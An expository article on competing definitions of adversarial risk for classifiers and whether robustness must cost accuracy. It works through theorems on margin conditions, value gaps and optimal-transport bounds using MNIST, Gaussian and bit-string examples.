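# Definitions of adversarial risk and whether robustness costs accuracy

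## Adversarial risk and what a trade-off with accuracy would mean

Adversarial risk is the probability that a classifier errs when an adversary may alter each input slightly before the classifier labels it. Machine learning researchers began studying it after finding that accurate image classifiers change their answers under alterations too small for people to notice. Many have since argued that a classifier must give up some accuracy to withstand such alterations, while others disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from the use of several definitions of adversarial risk, which differ in what counts as the right answer once the adversary has changed the input.

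### Inputs, labels and the Bayes classifier

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits often used for testing, illustrates the basic terms. An input x is a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, in effect a list of 784 numbers, and its label y is a digit from 0 to 9. The data distribution gives each pair of image and digit a probability, which is how often people write that image and mean that digit. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) treats MNIST's 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images as two samples from this distribution.

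The distribution also determines the probability of each label given the input. For a clearly written 3, the label 3 has a probability close to 1. A hurried vertical stroke with a small flag might have the label 1 with probability 0.7 and the label 7 with probability 0.3.

A classifier h is a function that assigns one label to every input. Its standard risk is Pr[h(x) ≠ y], the probability that it mislabels an unaltered input from the data distribution, and its standard accuracy is one minus that risk. The exact distribution of handwritten digits, for example, is unknown, so researchers estimate a digit classifier's standard risk by the share of test images it mislabels.

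A Bayes classifier picks the most probable label at each input, so it has the lowest possible standard risk. On the hurried stroke it predicts 1 and is wrong 30% of the time, and no classifier could do better there. One distribution can have several Bayes classifiers, because either choice is optimal where two labels tie for most probable, and labels on images that the distribution never produces don't affect standard risk. An adversary can push an input into those regions, so two Bayes classifiers may differ widely in robustness.

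### The perturbation ball

The adversary replaces x with some x′ from the perturbation ball B(x, ε), the set of all inputs within a radius ε of x. The ball's shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any coordinate. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the leaderboard's radius is 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. An ℓ∞ adversary may shift all of them by about 3% of the range, a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. An ℓ2 adversary may instead shift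 a single value by half the range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Each limit allows attacks that the other rules out, so a claim of robustness is hard to interpret without a norm and a radius.

Researchers choose ε in the hope that every picture inside the ball still shows the same thing as the original, but the geometry doesn't guarantee this.

### Three things to compare the answer with

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned an MNIST image of a 3 into an image of a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They measured distance here by the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 measure). To decide the true label of such an image, they asked a group of people and counted the label as changed when more than 70% agreed on a new one.

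Let the true label be c, with c(x) = 3 for the original image and c(x′) = 5 for the altered one. Some classifiers trained for robustness predict 3 for both images. Their prediction stays the same and matches the original label, but it is wrong for x′. A classifier that switches from 3 to 5 labels both images correctly, but its prediction has changed and no longer matches the original label. Which of the two has made an adversarial error depends on the definition of adversarial risk.

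Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by what it compares h(x′) with. There are three candidates, and each yields its own risk:

- Prediction-change risk compares it with the classifier's earlier answer: Pr[h(x′) ≠ h(x) for some x′ in B(x, ε)].
- Constant-in-the-ball risk compares it with the label of the original: Pr[h(x′) ≠ c(x) for some x′ in B(x, ε)]. Where labels are partly random, the drawn label y takes the place of c(x).
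- Error-region risk compares it with the altered input's own true label: Pr[h(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ in B(x, ε)].

On the doctored 3, prediction-change and constant-in-the-ball risk count switching to 5 as an error, while error-region risk counts staying with 3 as an error. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) uses a reference classifier g, such as human vision, and counts a perturbation from x to x′ as adversarial only if g gives both the same label and h agrees with g at x but not at x′. With human vision as g, the 20-pixel change doesn't count against either classifier, because people see a 3 before the change and a 5 after it.

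In the textbook adversarial example, a perturbation makes a classifier label a 3 as an 8, though everybody still sees a 3. All four definitions count this as an error. They can disagree when the ball around an input contains inputs with a different true label, or when the classifier is wrong on the unaltered input. If the ball contains no such inputs, constant-in-the-ball and error-region risk are equal. A classifier that labels every image a 3 has a prediction-change risk of zero, though it mislabels about nine digits in ten. As Diochnos and colleagues point out, prediction-change risk also equals error-region risk if a classifier is right on every unaltered input and no perturbation changes the true label.

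The term "true label" needs a definition. Learning theorists usually assume a target function that labels every input correctly, statisticians use the Bayes classifier, and experimenters ask people. These labels may disagree, especially on strange images that no one would write by hand.

### How the dispute arose

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which fits a model to the worst perturbed version of each training image that an attack can find. With few training images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. With more data the benefit shrank and then reversed, and on the full datasets stronger adversaries reduced standard accuracy further. To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a data distribution on which every highly accurate classifier,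 including the Bayes classifier, has low accuracy under attack, so more data does not help there. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) gave another construction in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

The replies objected to the definition of risk used in both constructions, constant-in-the-ball risk, which holds a classifier to the old label even where the true label has changed. Diochnos and colleagues observed that a classifier identical to the true labelling has an error-region risk of zero, yet may have a large constant-in-the-ball risk. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) made the same objection in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* and preferred to compare the prediction at x′ with the true label of x′. Suggala and colleagues went further and called the conflict between accuracy and robustness an illusion. They noted that people recognise images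 both accurately and robustly, and proved that the conflict disappears under their own definition when the reference classifier is a Bayes classifier.

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is correct about the quantity it concerns, but the replies dispute whether that quantity should be called risk. Constant-in-the-ball risk remains in use because, as Gourdeau and colleagues concede, one can evaluate it from the label of x and the classifier alone, without knowing the true label of every neighbour. Mu and Lim describe the matching notion of an adversarial example as the most intuitive and widely accepted one, but also report that researchers have never agreed on a measure of robustness. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) likewise finds no universally accepted definition. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*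 (Liu, 2026) adds that some apparently contradictory claims in the literature are compatible once one distinguishes the definitions.

The vocabulary does not make this easy. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, for example, write "robust risk" for what others call corrupted-instance risk. The main equivalents are these:

| h(x′) counts as wrong if it differs from | Name | Other names |
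|---|---|---|
| h(x) | prediction-change risk | prediction-change robust loss in Liu |
| c(x), or the drawn label y | constant-in-the-ball risk | corrupted-instance risk in Diochnos and colleagues and Pydi and Jog; robust risk in Dobriban and colleagues; robust error in Zhang and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues; expected adversarial loss in Tsipras and colleagues |
| c(x′) | error-region risk | exact-in-the-ball risk in Gourdeau and colleagues |
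| g(x), where g(x′) = g(x) and h(x) = g(x) | reference-labeller risk | adversarial risk with respect to a base classifier in Suggala and colleagues |

### Trade-off, value gap and observed loss

"Trade-off", like "robust", has more than one meaning. In the strict sense, a trade-off exists when no single classifier minimises both the standard risk and the adversarial risk in question. Dobriban and colleagues use the word this way and point out that more data, more computation or a richer family of models cannot remove such a trade-off, because there is no such classifier to find.

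A construction by Zhang and colleagues shows an extreme trade-off. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The Bayes classifier follows the stripes and has a standard risk of 0, but its constant-in-the-ball risk is 100% because a step of at most ε from any point reaches a stripe with the opposite label. A classifier that always answers "positive" gets half the inputs wrong, with or without an adversary, and 50% is the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk that any classifier can reach here. No classifier therefore minimizes both risks.

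A value gap is a weaker finding. It means that the lowest achievable constant-in-the-ball risk exceeds the lowest achievable standard risk, which can happen even when one classifier attains both minima. Suppose two equally common classes have one-dimensional inputs, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around −1 and +1. The Bayes classifier puts its boundary at 0 and has a standard risk of 15.9%. Against an adversary with ε = 0.5, the best boundary is still 0, because the problem is symmetric, but the risk rises to 30.9%. Minimizing the risk under attack therefore does not reduce standard accuracy. Dobriban and colleagues proved that one classifier also minimizes both risks for two balanced Gaussian classes in any dimension under the ℓ2 norm.

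They also proved that the two optimal boundaries no longer coincide when the classes are imbalanced. If 80% of the inputs come from the class around +1, the Bayes boundary is at about −0.69, and the boundary with the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk is at about −1.39, further toward the rarer class. Moving the boundary from the first position to the second lowers the constant-in-the-ball risk from 20.8% to 18.6% but raises the standard risk from 11.2% to 13.7%. This is a trade-off in the strict sense, though a mild one.

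Under this definition, a trade-off implies a value gap. Zhang and colleagues write constant-in-the-ball risk as the standard risk plus a "boundary error", the probability that an input is correctly labelled but lies within ε of the decision boundary. A classifier's constant-in-the-ball risk is therefore never below its standard risk. If the two minimum risks were equal, any classifier that reached the adversarial minimum would also reach the standard minimum, and there would be no trade-off. The balanced Gaussian classes show that a value gap can exist without a trade-off.

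An observed loss of accuracy is a fact about particular trained models. Bunzel measured it for 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. For the 98 CIFAR-10 models at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, standard accuracy averaged 87.5%, which is 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary model and 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. Across the four benchmarks, the average architecture-matched gap ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points. About half of those matches use a related architecture because no figure exists for the model's own. With exact matches only, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points.

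These losses are large and consistent, and they matter to anyone deploying such a model, but they do not establish a trade-off in the strict sense. A trained model reflects a finite sample, a fixed architecture and an imperfect training procedure, so there may be a more accurate and more robust classifier that training did not find. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, describe a similar argument by Nakkiran, who proved that accuracy and robustness conflict severely among linear classifiers on one problem and attributed the conflict to the simplicity of the linear family. Their own theorem covers all classifiers for two classes, under smoothness conditions on the data. It shows that the decision region with the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk lies within a distance of order √ε of the Bayes classifier's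 region, or of order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. The two regions need not coincide, so a strict trade-off can remain, but its possible size shrinks with ε.

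## Constant-in-the-ball risk: the perturbed point keeps its original label

Constant-in-the-ball risk is the definition under which the striped interval and the imbalanced Gaussian classes force a trade-off. For a classifier h and a drawn label y, it is

R_ε(h) = Pr[h(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x, ε)].

The adversary may inspect x, y and h before choosing x′. At ε = 0 the ball contains only x, so R_ε(h) equals the standard risk R(h). A larger ball gives the adversary more choices, so R_ε(h) never falls as ε grows.

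Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, model the problem as a game. An adversary replaces a clean input with one of m corrupted versions, and the learner must label the clean input from the corrupted version alone. The learner tries to minimise the expected error and the adversary tries to maximise it. The value of this game is the lowest error rate any learner can achieve. Constant-in-the-ball risk describes the same game with the perturbation ball in place of the m versions. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (2019) finds the same notion in later work on adversarial training.

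### Standard risk plus boundary error

In symbols, the split of this risk into standard risk and boundary error is

R_ε(h) = R(h) + Pr[h(x) = y, and h(x′) ≠ h(x) for some x′ in B(x, ε)].

No input counts towards both terms, because the first covers inputs that h already mislabels and the second covers inputs that h labels correctly until the adversary moves them. Zhang and colleagues turned the formula into a training method called TRADES. Error counts are intractable to minimise directly because each input's error jumps between 0 and 1, so TRADES replaces both terms with smooth substitutes. The first rewards a confident correct answer at x, and the second, weighted by a tuning constant, penalises the difference between the model's outputs at x and at the worst x′ in the ball. On the striped interval, the solution moves from the Bayes classifier to the constant one as the weight on the second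 substitute grows. On real images, the method reached about 57% accuracy against attackers with full access to the model, compared with at most about 47% for the earlier defences in one review of the same setting.

Boundary error depends on the labels as well as on the classifier, which makes it awkward to bound. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, replace it with the prediction-change risk, written P_ε(h) here, which counts a change of answer whether or not h(x) is correct. If R* is the lowest achievable standard risk and there are two classes, then

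½[(R(h) − R*) + P_ε(h)] ≤ R_ε(h) − R* ≤ (R(h) − R*) + P_ε(h).

The inequality holds at each input, so it also holds on average over all inputs. If the more probable label at an input has probability q, a Bayes classifier errs there with probability 1 − q. If h gives both labels somewhere in the ball, the adversary can make it err whichever label is drawn, so its error probability is 1, which exceeds the Bayes classifier's by q. If h gives one label throughout the ball, the adversary cannot change its prediction, and the excess is 0 where h agrees with the Bayes classifier and 2q − 1 where it does not. For example, the hurried pen stroke is a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 7 with probability 0.3. A classifier that answers 1 there but 7 somewhere in the ball has an excess of 0.7, which lies between the bounds of 0.5 and 1.

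For a fixed classifier h, P_ε(h) depends only on the input distribution, so one can estimate it from unlabelled data. Excess adversarial risk is, up to a factor of two, ordinary inaccuracy plus the share of inputs near the decision boundary.

### Two points at a distance D

The smallest useful example has only two inputs, a and b, which occur equally often. Input a always has label 0, input b always has label 1, and they are a distance D apart. Every Bayes classifier labels both correctly, so its standard risk is 0. The lowest adversarial risk depends on how D compares with ε.

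If D exceeds 2ε, the balls around a and b do not overlap. A classifier that gives every point the label of the nearer input is then correct throughout both balls, so both of its risks are 0.

If D is more than ε but at most 2ε, the midpoint lies in both balls. Whatever label h gives the midpoint, the adversary can move one of the two inputs there and cause an error, so every classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk of at least 1/2. The classifier that answers 0 throughout the ball around a and 1 everywhere else attains this bound with perfect standard accuracy. The adversary cannot cause an error on a, and b lies outside the ball around a, so the classifier labels b correctly unless the adversary moves it into that ball. There is a value gap, because the lowest adversarial risk is 1/2 and the lowest standard risk is 0, but no trade-off, because one classifier attains both.

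If D is at most ε, a and b lie in each other's balls. The adversary can replace either input with the other, so every perfectly accurate classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1. A constant classifier mislabels one of the two inputs, with or without an adversary, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is 1/2, the lowest possible. No classifier minimises both this risk and the standard risk, so there is a trade-off.

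| Distance between the inputs | Lowest R_ε with perfect accuracy | R_ε of a constant classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D > 2ε | 0 | 1/2 | no value gap |
| ε < D ≤ 2ε | 1/2 | 1/2 | value gap, no trade-off |
| D ≤ ε | 1 | 1/2 | trade-off |

In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) use an example with two points less than ε apart to show how such a trade-off affects learning. A learning method is consistent if its risk approaches the lowest possible value as the training data grow. In this example, no method can be consistent for both risks, because a method that approaches the minimum of one ends up 1/2 above the minimum of the other.

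At intermediate distances, a perfectly accurate classifier and a constant one both have the lowest adversarial risk, so a training procedure that minimises only R_ε could return either, and might lose half the accuracy although no trade-off requires it. The lowest adversarial risk is also sensitive to the radius. For inputs one unit apart, it is 0 at ε = 0.49 and 1/2 at ε = 0.51. The midpoint argument pairs inputs with opposite labels that lie within 2ε of each other. The same pairing, written as an optimal transport problem, gives the lowest adversarial risk for any two-class distribution.

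### True labellings that score worse than a constant

A perfectly accurate classifier can have a higher constant-in-the-ball risk than a constant classifier, even on ordinary functions. Gourdeau (2023) calculates this in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* for strings of n bits, where the ball of radius ε around x contains every string that differs from x in at most ε places. In this example, all strings are equally likely and the adversary can flip one bit, so ε = 1.

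A parity function selects some of the bits and gives the label 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Flipping any selected bit changes the label. If the classifier is the true function c, the adversary succeeds on every string, so R_1(c) = 1. A constant classifier is wrong on half the strings, and flipping a bit doesn't change its output, so its risk is 1/2.

A conjunction of k variables gives the label 1 only if all k selected bits are 1. The adversary can defeat the true function on two groups of strings. In one group all the selected bits are 1, which happens with probability 1/2^k, and flipping any of them changes the label to 0. In the other group exactly one selected bit is 0, which happens with probability k/2^k, and flipping that bit changes the label to 1. The total is

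R_1(c) = (k + 1)/2^k.

The classifier that always answers 0 errs only on the strings labelled 1, so its risk is 1/2^k. The true function therefore has k + 1 times that risk. For k = 3 the risks are 50% for the true function and 12.5% for the classifier that always answers 0. For k = 10 they are about 1.1% and 0.1%. This difference is small in absolute terms because a long conjunction is almost always 0.

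Decision lists, which apply rules in order, show the same effect. Suppose a list begins "if bit i is 1, answer 0; otherwise, if bit j is 1, answer 1". Whenever bit j is 1, flipping bit i changes the answer. Bit j is 1 in half of all strings, so the true function has a risk of at least 1/2, while the better of the two constant classifiers has a risk of at most 1/2.

All these labels are certain, so none of the true function's risk comes from noise. Gourdeau also describes the limiting case, where the ball covers the whole space and a constant function has the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk, whatever the true function is.

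### The margin condition

In the two-point example, the value gap disappears once the balls around the two oppositely labeled points no longer overlap. Chowdhury and Urner proved more generally that, for two classes, the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk equals the lowest standard risk if and only if the margin condition holds, meaning that some Bayes classifier is constant on the ball around almost every input.

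If a Bayes classifier h meets the condition, the adversary changes its answer with probability zero, so R_ε(h) = R(h) = R*. Every classifier's adversarial risk is at least its standard risk, which is at least R*, so h also minimizes adversarial risk.

For the other direction, suppose that every Bayes classifier gives both labels within the balls around some positive share of inputs. On those inputs the adversary can always cause an error, whereas without an adversary a Bayes classifier errs with probability at most 1/2. Its adversarial risk is therefore strictly above R*. Any other classifier has a standard risk above R*, and its adversarial risk is at least as high, so every classifier has an adversarial risk above R*. The proof also needs some classifier to attain the lowest adversarial risk, since otherwise the risks of a sequence of classifiers might approach R* without reaching it. Morris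 and colleagues cite proofs that such a classifier exists, whether or not the balls include their edge.

The theorem requires only that some Bayes classifier meet the condition, because others may be needlessly fragile. In the earlier example of two points more than 2ε apart, the classifier that outputs 1 at b and 0 everywhere else has a standard risk of 0. But an arbitrarily small perturbation of b changes its output, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. The classifier that gives each input the label of the nearer point has standard and adversarial risks of 0.

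The condition doesn't require deterministic labels either. Suggala and colleagues built a test distribution from two squares with a margin of 1 between them and label noise of 30%. A classifier with its boundary midway between the squares is wrong 30% of the time, and no adversary with a radius below 1/2 can raise that error rate. The noise increases the minimum standard and adversarial risks equally, so there is no gap between them. Chowdhury and Urner point out that a constant-in-the-ball risk of exactly 0 does require deterministic labels, and that inputs with opposite labels must also lie at least 2ε apart.

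The condition fails for the two normal distributions centred on −1 and +1, for any radius. Inputs occur everywhere on the line, so some lie within the radius of any decision boundary, and the value gap is unavoidable. For images, Gourdeau expects the condition to hold more often in CIFAR-10, where classes such as boats and dogs are well separated, than among handwritten digits.

A distribution that nearly meets the condition nearly avoids the conflict. Let δ be the share of inputs whose ball crosses the boundary of a chosen Bayes classifier h_B. Chowdhury and Urner proved that the adversarial risk of h_B is then within δ of the lowest possible, and that every classifier with the lowest adversarial risk has a standard risk within δ of R*. Both facts follow from the chain

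R* ≤ lowest R_ε ≤ R_ε(h_B) ≤ R* + δ,

because a classifier's standard risk never exceeds its adversarial risk. If 2% of inputs lie within ε of the Bayes boundary, maximal robustness costs at most two percentage points of accuracy.

The bound concerns risks and does not guarantee that the classifiers make similar predictions. They disagree on at most a share δ of inputs when labels are certain, but can disagree on half when labels are noisy, as a version of Chowdhury and Urner's example shows. Inputs are spread evenly over two separate rectangles, each two units high, and the label 1 has probability 55% in the upper half of each and 45% in the lower half. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 only in the upper halves and has a standard risk of 45%. At ε = 0.1, a tenth of the inputs lie within reach of its decision boundary, which raises its adversarial risk to 50.5%. Both risks are 50% for a constant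 classifier, and no classifier has a lower adversarial risk here. The constant classifier's standard risk is five points higher than the Bayes classifier's and its adversarial risk is half a point lower, and the two disagree on half of the inputs.

### How much weight the adversary gets

Suggala and colleagues studied an objective that combines the two concerns:

J_λ(h) = R(h) + λ[R_ε(h) − R(h)].

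The bracket is the boundary error, and λ is its weight. At λ = 0 the objective is the standard risk, and at λ = 1 it is the constant-in-the-ball risk. They proved that under the margin condition every minimiser of J_λ is a Bayes classifier. This is because some Bayes classifier has no boundary error and so reaches J_λ = R*, while any less accurate classifier has a standard risk above R* and therefore a larger J_λ.

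They also proved a converse. If no Bayes classifier meets the margin condition, then for a large enough λ no minimiser of J_λ is a Bayes classifier. A constant classifier has no boundary error, so its J_λ stays the same as λ grows, whereas the J_λ of every Bayes classifier grows without limit. Because the theorem concerns large λ, it doesn't prove that failing the margin condition always creates a trade-off in the strict sense, which concerns λ = 1.

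The margin condition can fail even when an accurate classifier has a lower J_λ than a constant one. In the two-point example, the condition fails when D lies between ε and 2ε. The best accurate classifier then has J_λ = λ/2 and a constant classifier has J_λ = 1/2, so the constant classifier is better only when λ exceeds 1. For the balanced normal classes, the condition fails at every radius. At ε = 0.5, the Bayes classifier has a standard risk of 15.9% and a boundary error of 15.0%, so the constant classifier has a lower J_λ only when λ exceeds about 2.3.

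A weight λ between 0 and 1 can be read as the share of inputs the adversary alters, because the expected error is then (1 − λ)R(h) + λR_ε(h) = J_λ(h). A λ above 1 gives boundary errors more weight than attacks on every input would justify, but a designer might still want it if errors under attack do more harm than ordinary ones. If one classifier minimises both R and R_ε, it is the best choice at every attack rate. Otherwise, the best choice can depend on the rate. With two points less than ε apart, for example, the constant classifier is better only if more than half of all inputs are attacked.

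### How large the cost can be

When the margin condition fails, the size of the value gap depends on how the label probabilities behave near the boundary. Zhang, Peng and Yang worked out the worst case for two classes whose inputs cover a cube fairly evenly. They describe a distribution by two exponents. The smoothness exponent β limits how quickly the probability of a label changes between nearby inputs, and at β = 1 the change is at most proportional to the distance. The exponent α limits how many inputs are nearly tied between the two labels. The share of inputs whose probability of label 1 is within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^α.

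At β = 1 and α = 1/2, the worst-case gap is of order ε^(3/4), so halving the radius ε reduces it by only about 40%. The gap remains even for a learner who knows the distribution exactly.

The exponent comes from the choice between following and ignoring a switch in the more probable label over a short stretch of inputs of width w. At β = 1, the label probability there differs from 1/2 by at most about w, so a classifier that ignores the switch adds about w × w = w² to its standard risk. A classifier that follows the switch has a decision boundary there, which exposes a strip of inputs about ε wide to attack. Ignoring the switch adds less risk when w is below about √ε. The most robust classifier therefore drops the finest detail of the Bayes classifier and keeps the coarser features.

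Zhang, Peng and Yang also asked how much robustness is possible under a cap on the loss of ordinary accuracy. If β = 1 and α = 1/2 again, data are plentiful and constant factors are ignored, then at ε = 0.01 a cap of 0.1 percentage points on the excess standard risk leaves an excess adversarial risk of about 10%. Loosening the cap to about 3 points lowers the excess adversarial risk to about 3%, and loosening the cap further has no effect. In their simulation with 3,000 samples from a one-dimensional distribution, the excess adversarial risk showed the same pattern as the cap loosened: it was flat, then declined, then was flat again.

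The curve applies to the worst distribution in a class, and the tradeoff may be milder for a particular distribution. The conflict between the best rates can also be slight. In one of the paper's examples, the radius shrinks as the number of samples n grows, and a method that keeps the best possible rate for standard risk has an excess adversarial risk larger than necessary by a factor of order n^(1/24). Ignoring constants, that factor is about 1.8 for a million samples.

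### Recovering the original label

The case for constant-in-the-ball risk is that an attacker starts from a real input, and the user wants the label of that input. Diochnos and colleagues chose the name "corrupted instance" because the classifier receives only the altered version, but the goal is the true label of the original. Suppose a customer writes a 3 on a form and a forger changes 20 pixels so that everybody reads a 5. The bank wants to know what the customer wrote, so if its system answers 5, the forgery has succeeded, even though the system described the altered image correctly.

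On this view, a true function can have high risk because it correctly labels the string it receives, while the learner has to recover the label of the original string. Take a parity function under the uniform distribution, where half of all strings have label 1. An adversary who flips one selected bit in every string reverses every label, so the parity function always gets the original label wrong. If the adversary instead flips that bit at random half the time, the string the learner receives is equally likely to have come from a string with either label. No method can then do better than guessing, so the lowest achievable risk is 1/2.

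The argument applies only when there is an original input whose label matters, and many studies of robustness have no such input. A researcher who wants to know whether a network has learned to recognise digits treats x′ as one more picture to classify, so constant-in-the-ball risk still penalises correct answers. Minimising it would then favour classifiers that ignore real differences between digits, with the constant classifier as the extreme case. The forger's case is also less simple, since some customers really do write a 5 that resembles the altered 3. A system that answers 3 to both recovers the forged original but misreads the genuine 5. Which error matters more depends on how often each case occurs, and constant-in-the-ball risk leaves that out because it treats every input as attacked.

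Gourdeau therefore makes the choice of definition depend on the problem. Constant-in-the-ball risk suits data with a margin, or true functions that seldom change under small perturbations, while error-region risk suits problems where many inputs may lie near the true boundary. *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022) keeps the original label but varies the radius, shrinking the ball where the classes lie close together.

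## The lowest achievable adversarial risk as an optimal transport cost

When two inputs with opposite labels lie within 2ε of each other, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, where every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. The lowest constant-in-the-ball risk for a whole distribution therefore depends on how much of one class can be paired with points of the other class within 2ε. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost, gives an exact formula for this risk. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved the formula for two equally common classes in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

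### Couplings and transport cost

Let p₀ be the distribution of inputs with label 0 and p₁ the distribution of inputs with label 1. A coupling of the two is a joint distribution of pairs (X₀, X₁) in which X₀ follows p₀ and X₁ follows p₁. It is like a plan for moving a pile of sand shaped like p₀ into a pile shaped like p₁, which lists how much sand goes from each place in the first pile to each place in the second. A cost function assigns a cost to each move. The cost of a plan is the average cost of its moves, weighted by the amount of sand moved, and the optimal transport cost is the lowest average cost that any plan achieves.

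For adversarial risk, a journey of at most 2ε is free and any longer journey costs 1. The cost of a coupling is then the probability that its paired points lie more than 2ε apart, and the optimal transport cost is

D_ε(p₀, p₁) = the smallest value of Pr[d(X₀, X₁) > 2ε] over all couplings.

Suppose each class has three equally likely inputs on a line, at 0, 1.8 and 5 for label 0 and at 0.9, 2.6 and 9 for label 1. With ε = 0.5, a pair has cost 0 if its inputs are at most 1 apart and cost 1 otherwise. Pairing 0 with 0.9, 1.8 with 2.6, and 5 with 9 gives a total cost of 1/3, since only the last pair is more than 1 apart. Pairing 1.8 with 0.9 instead would leave both 0 and 2.6 without a partner within distance 1 and raise the total to 2/3. No plan has a cost below 1/3, because 5 is more than 1 away from every input with label 1, so D_ε = 1/3.

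### The formula and why it holds

For two equally common classes,

lowest R_ε = ½[1 − D_ε(p₀, p₁)].

In the example, the lowest adversarial risk is ½(1 − 1/3) = 1/3, even though the lowest standard risk is 0 because the six inputs are distinct.

The proof has two halves. The first shows that no classifier does better. Take any classifier h and any coupling, and draw a pair (X₀, X₁). If the two points lie within 2ε of each other, the adversary can cause an error on at least one of them by moving it to their midpoint. Because the classes are equally common, R_ε(h) is half the expected number of errors per pair, and therefore

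R_ε(h) ≥ ½ Pr[d(X₀, X₁) ≤ 2ε].

This is true of every coupling, and the coupling with the fewest distant pairs gives the strongest bound, ½[1 − D_ε].

The second half shows that some classifier reaches the bound, or comes as close to it as one likes. It uses Strassen's theorem, a classical result on couplings. For a closed set A of inputs, let A^{2ε} be the set of all points within 2ε of A. Class-1 mass inside A can pair for free only with class-0 mass inside A^{2ε}, so any excess p₁(A) − p₀(A^{2ε}) has to pay. Strassen's theorem states that the largest such excess, over all choices of A, equals the whole transport cost D_ε. Now choose an A with the largest excess and consider the classifier that answers 1 within ε of A and 0 everywhere else. A class-1 input in A is safe, since its entire ball gets the label 1. The adversary can defeat the classifier on a class-0 input only if that input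 lies within 2ε of A. The risk is therefore at most

½[1 − p₁(A)] + ½ p₀(A^{2ε}) = ½[1 − D_ε].

In the six-point example, A can be the set of all three class-1 inputs. The resulting classifier outputs 1 within 0.5 of 0.9, 2.6 or 9 and outputs 0 elsewhere. It classifies all six inputs correctly without an adversary, and under attack it fails only on 0 and 1.8.

Dohmatob (2020) points out in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* that the version with the threshold 2ε needs a space in which any two points have a midpoint. If every two distinct inputs are exactly 1 apart and ε = 0.5, the adversary cannot move anything, yet every pair lies within 2ε, so the formula wrongly gives a risk of 1/2. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid this by giving a pair zero transport cost only if the two neighbourhoods share a point. The two conditions agree for images under the usual norms.

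At ε = 0 the formula must return the ordinary Bayes risk, and it does. Only identical points now pair for free, so D₀ is the smallest probability that X₀ and X₁ differ, a quantity known as the total variation distance. The mass that can stay put is the overlap of the two distributions. A Bayes classifier errs on exactly half of that overlap, because at each point it sacrifices the less probable label. The value gap is the difference between the two cases:

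lowest R_ε − lowest R = ½[D₀ − D_ε].

A larger radius ε gives more pairs zero transport cost, so D_ε never increases and the gap never shrinks. Once the two classes can be matched so that every pair lies within 2ε, D_ε is 0 and no classifier has lower adversarial risk than a constant one.

### Two normal distributions

In the earlier example, the two balanced classes are normal with variance 1, with class 0 centred on −1 and class 1 on +1. If ε = 0.5, the adversary can shift every class-0 input up by 0.5 and every class-1 input down by 0.5, which leaves normal distributions with means −0.5 and +0.5. The two shifted curves share an area of 2Q(0.5) = 0.617, where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Inputs from the two classes that land on the same point in this area were exactly 1 apart before the shift, so they can be paired. Some coupling therefore has only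 38.3% of its pairs more than 1 apart, so the lowest adversarial risk is at least ½(1 − 0.383) = 0.309.

The threshold at 0 achieves this lower bound. The adversary can defeat it on a class-0 input above −0.5, which has probability Q(0.5) = 0.309, and the probability is the same for class 1 by symmetry. The coupling and the threshold are therefore both optimal. Since this threshold is also the Bayes classifier, there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness here.

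The optimal coupling pairs as much mass as possible at a distance of at most 1 and pairs the rest at any distance. The more obvious coupling, which moves every class-0 input up by 2, keeps the points in order but leaves every pair 2 apart, so at ε = 0.5 every pair adds to the transport cost.

| ε | Smallest share of pairs more than 2ε apart | Lowest adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of the threshold at 0 |
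|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 0.25 | 0.547 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.691 |

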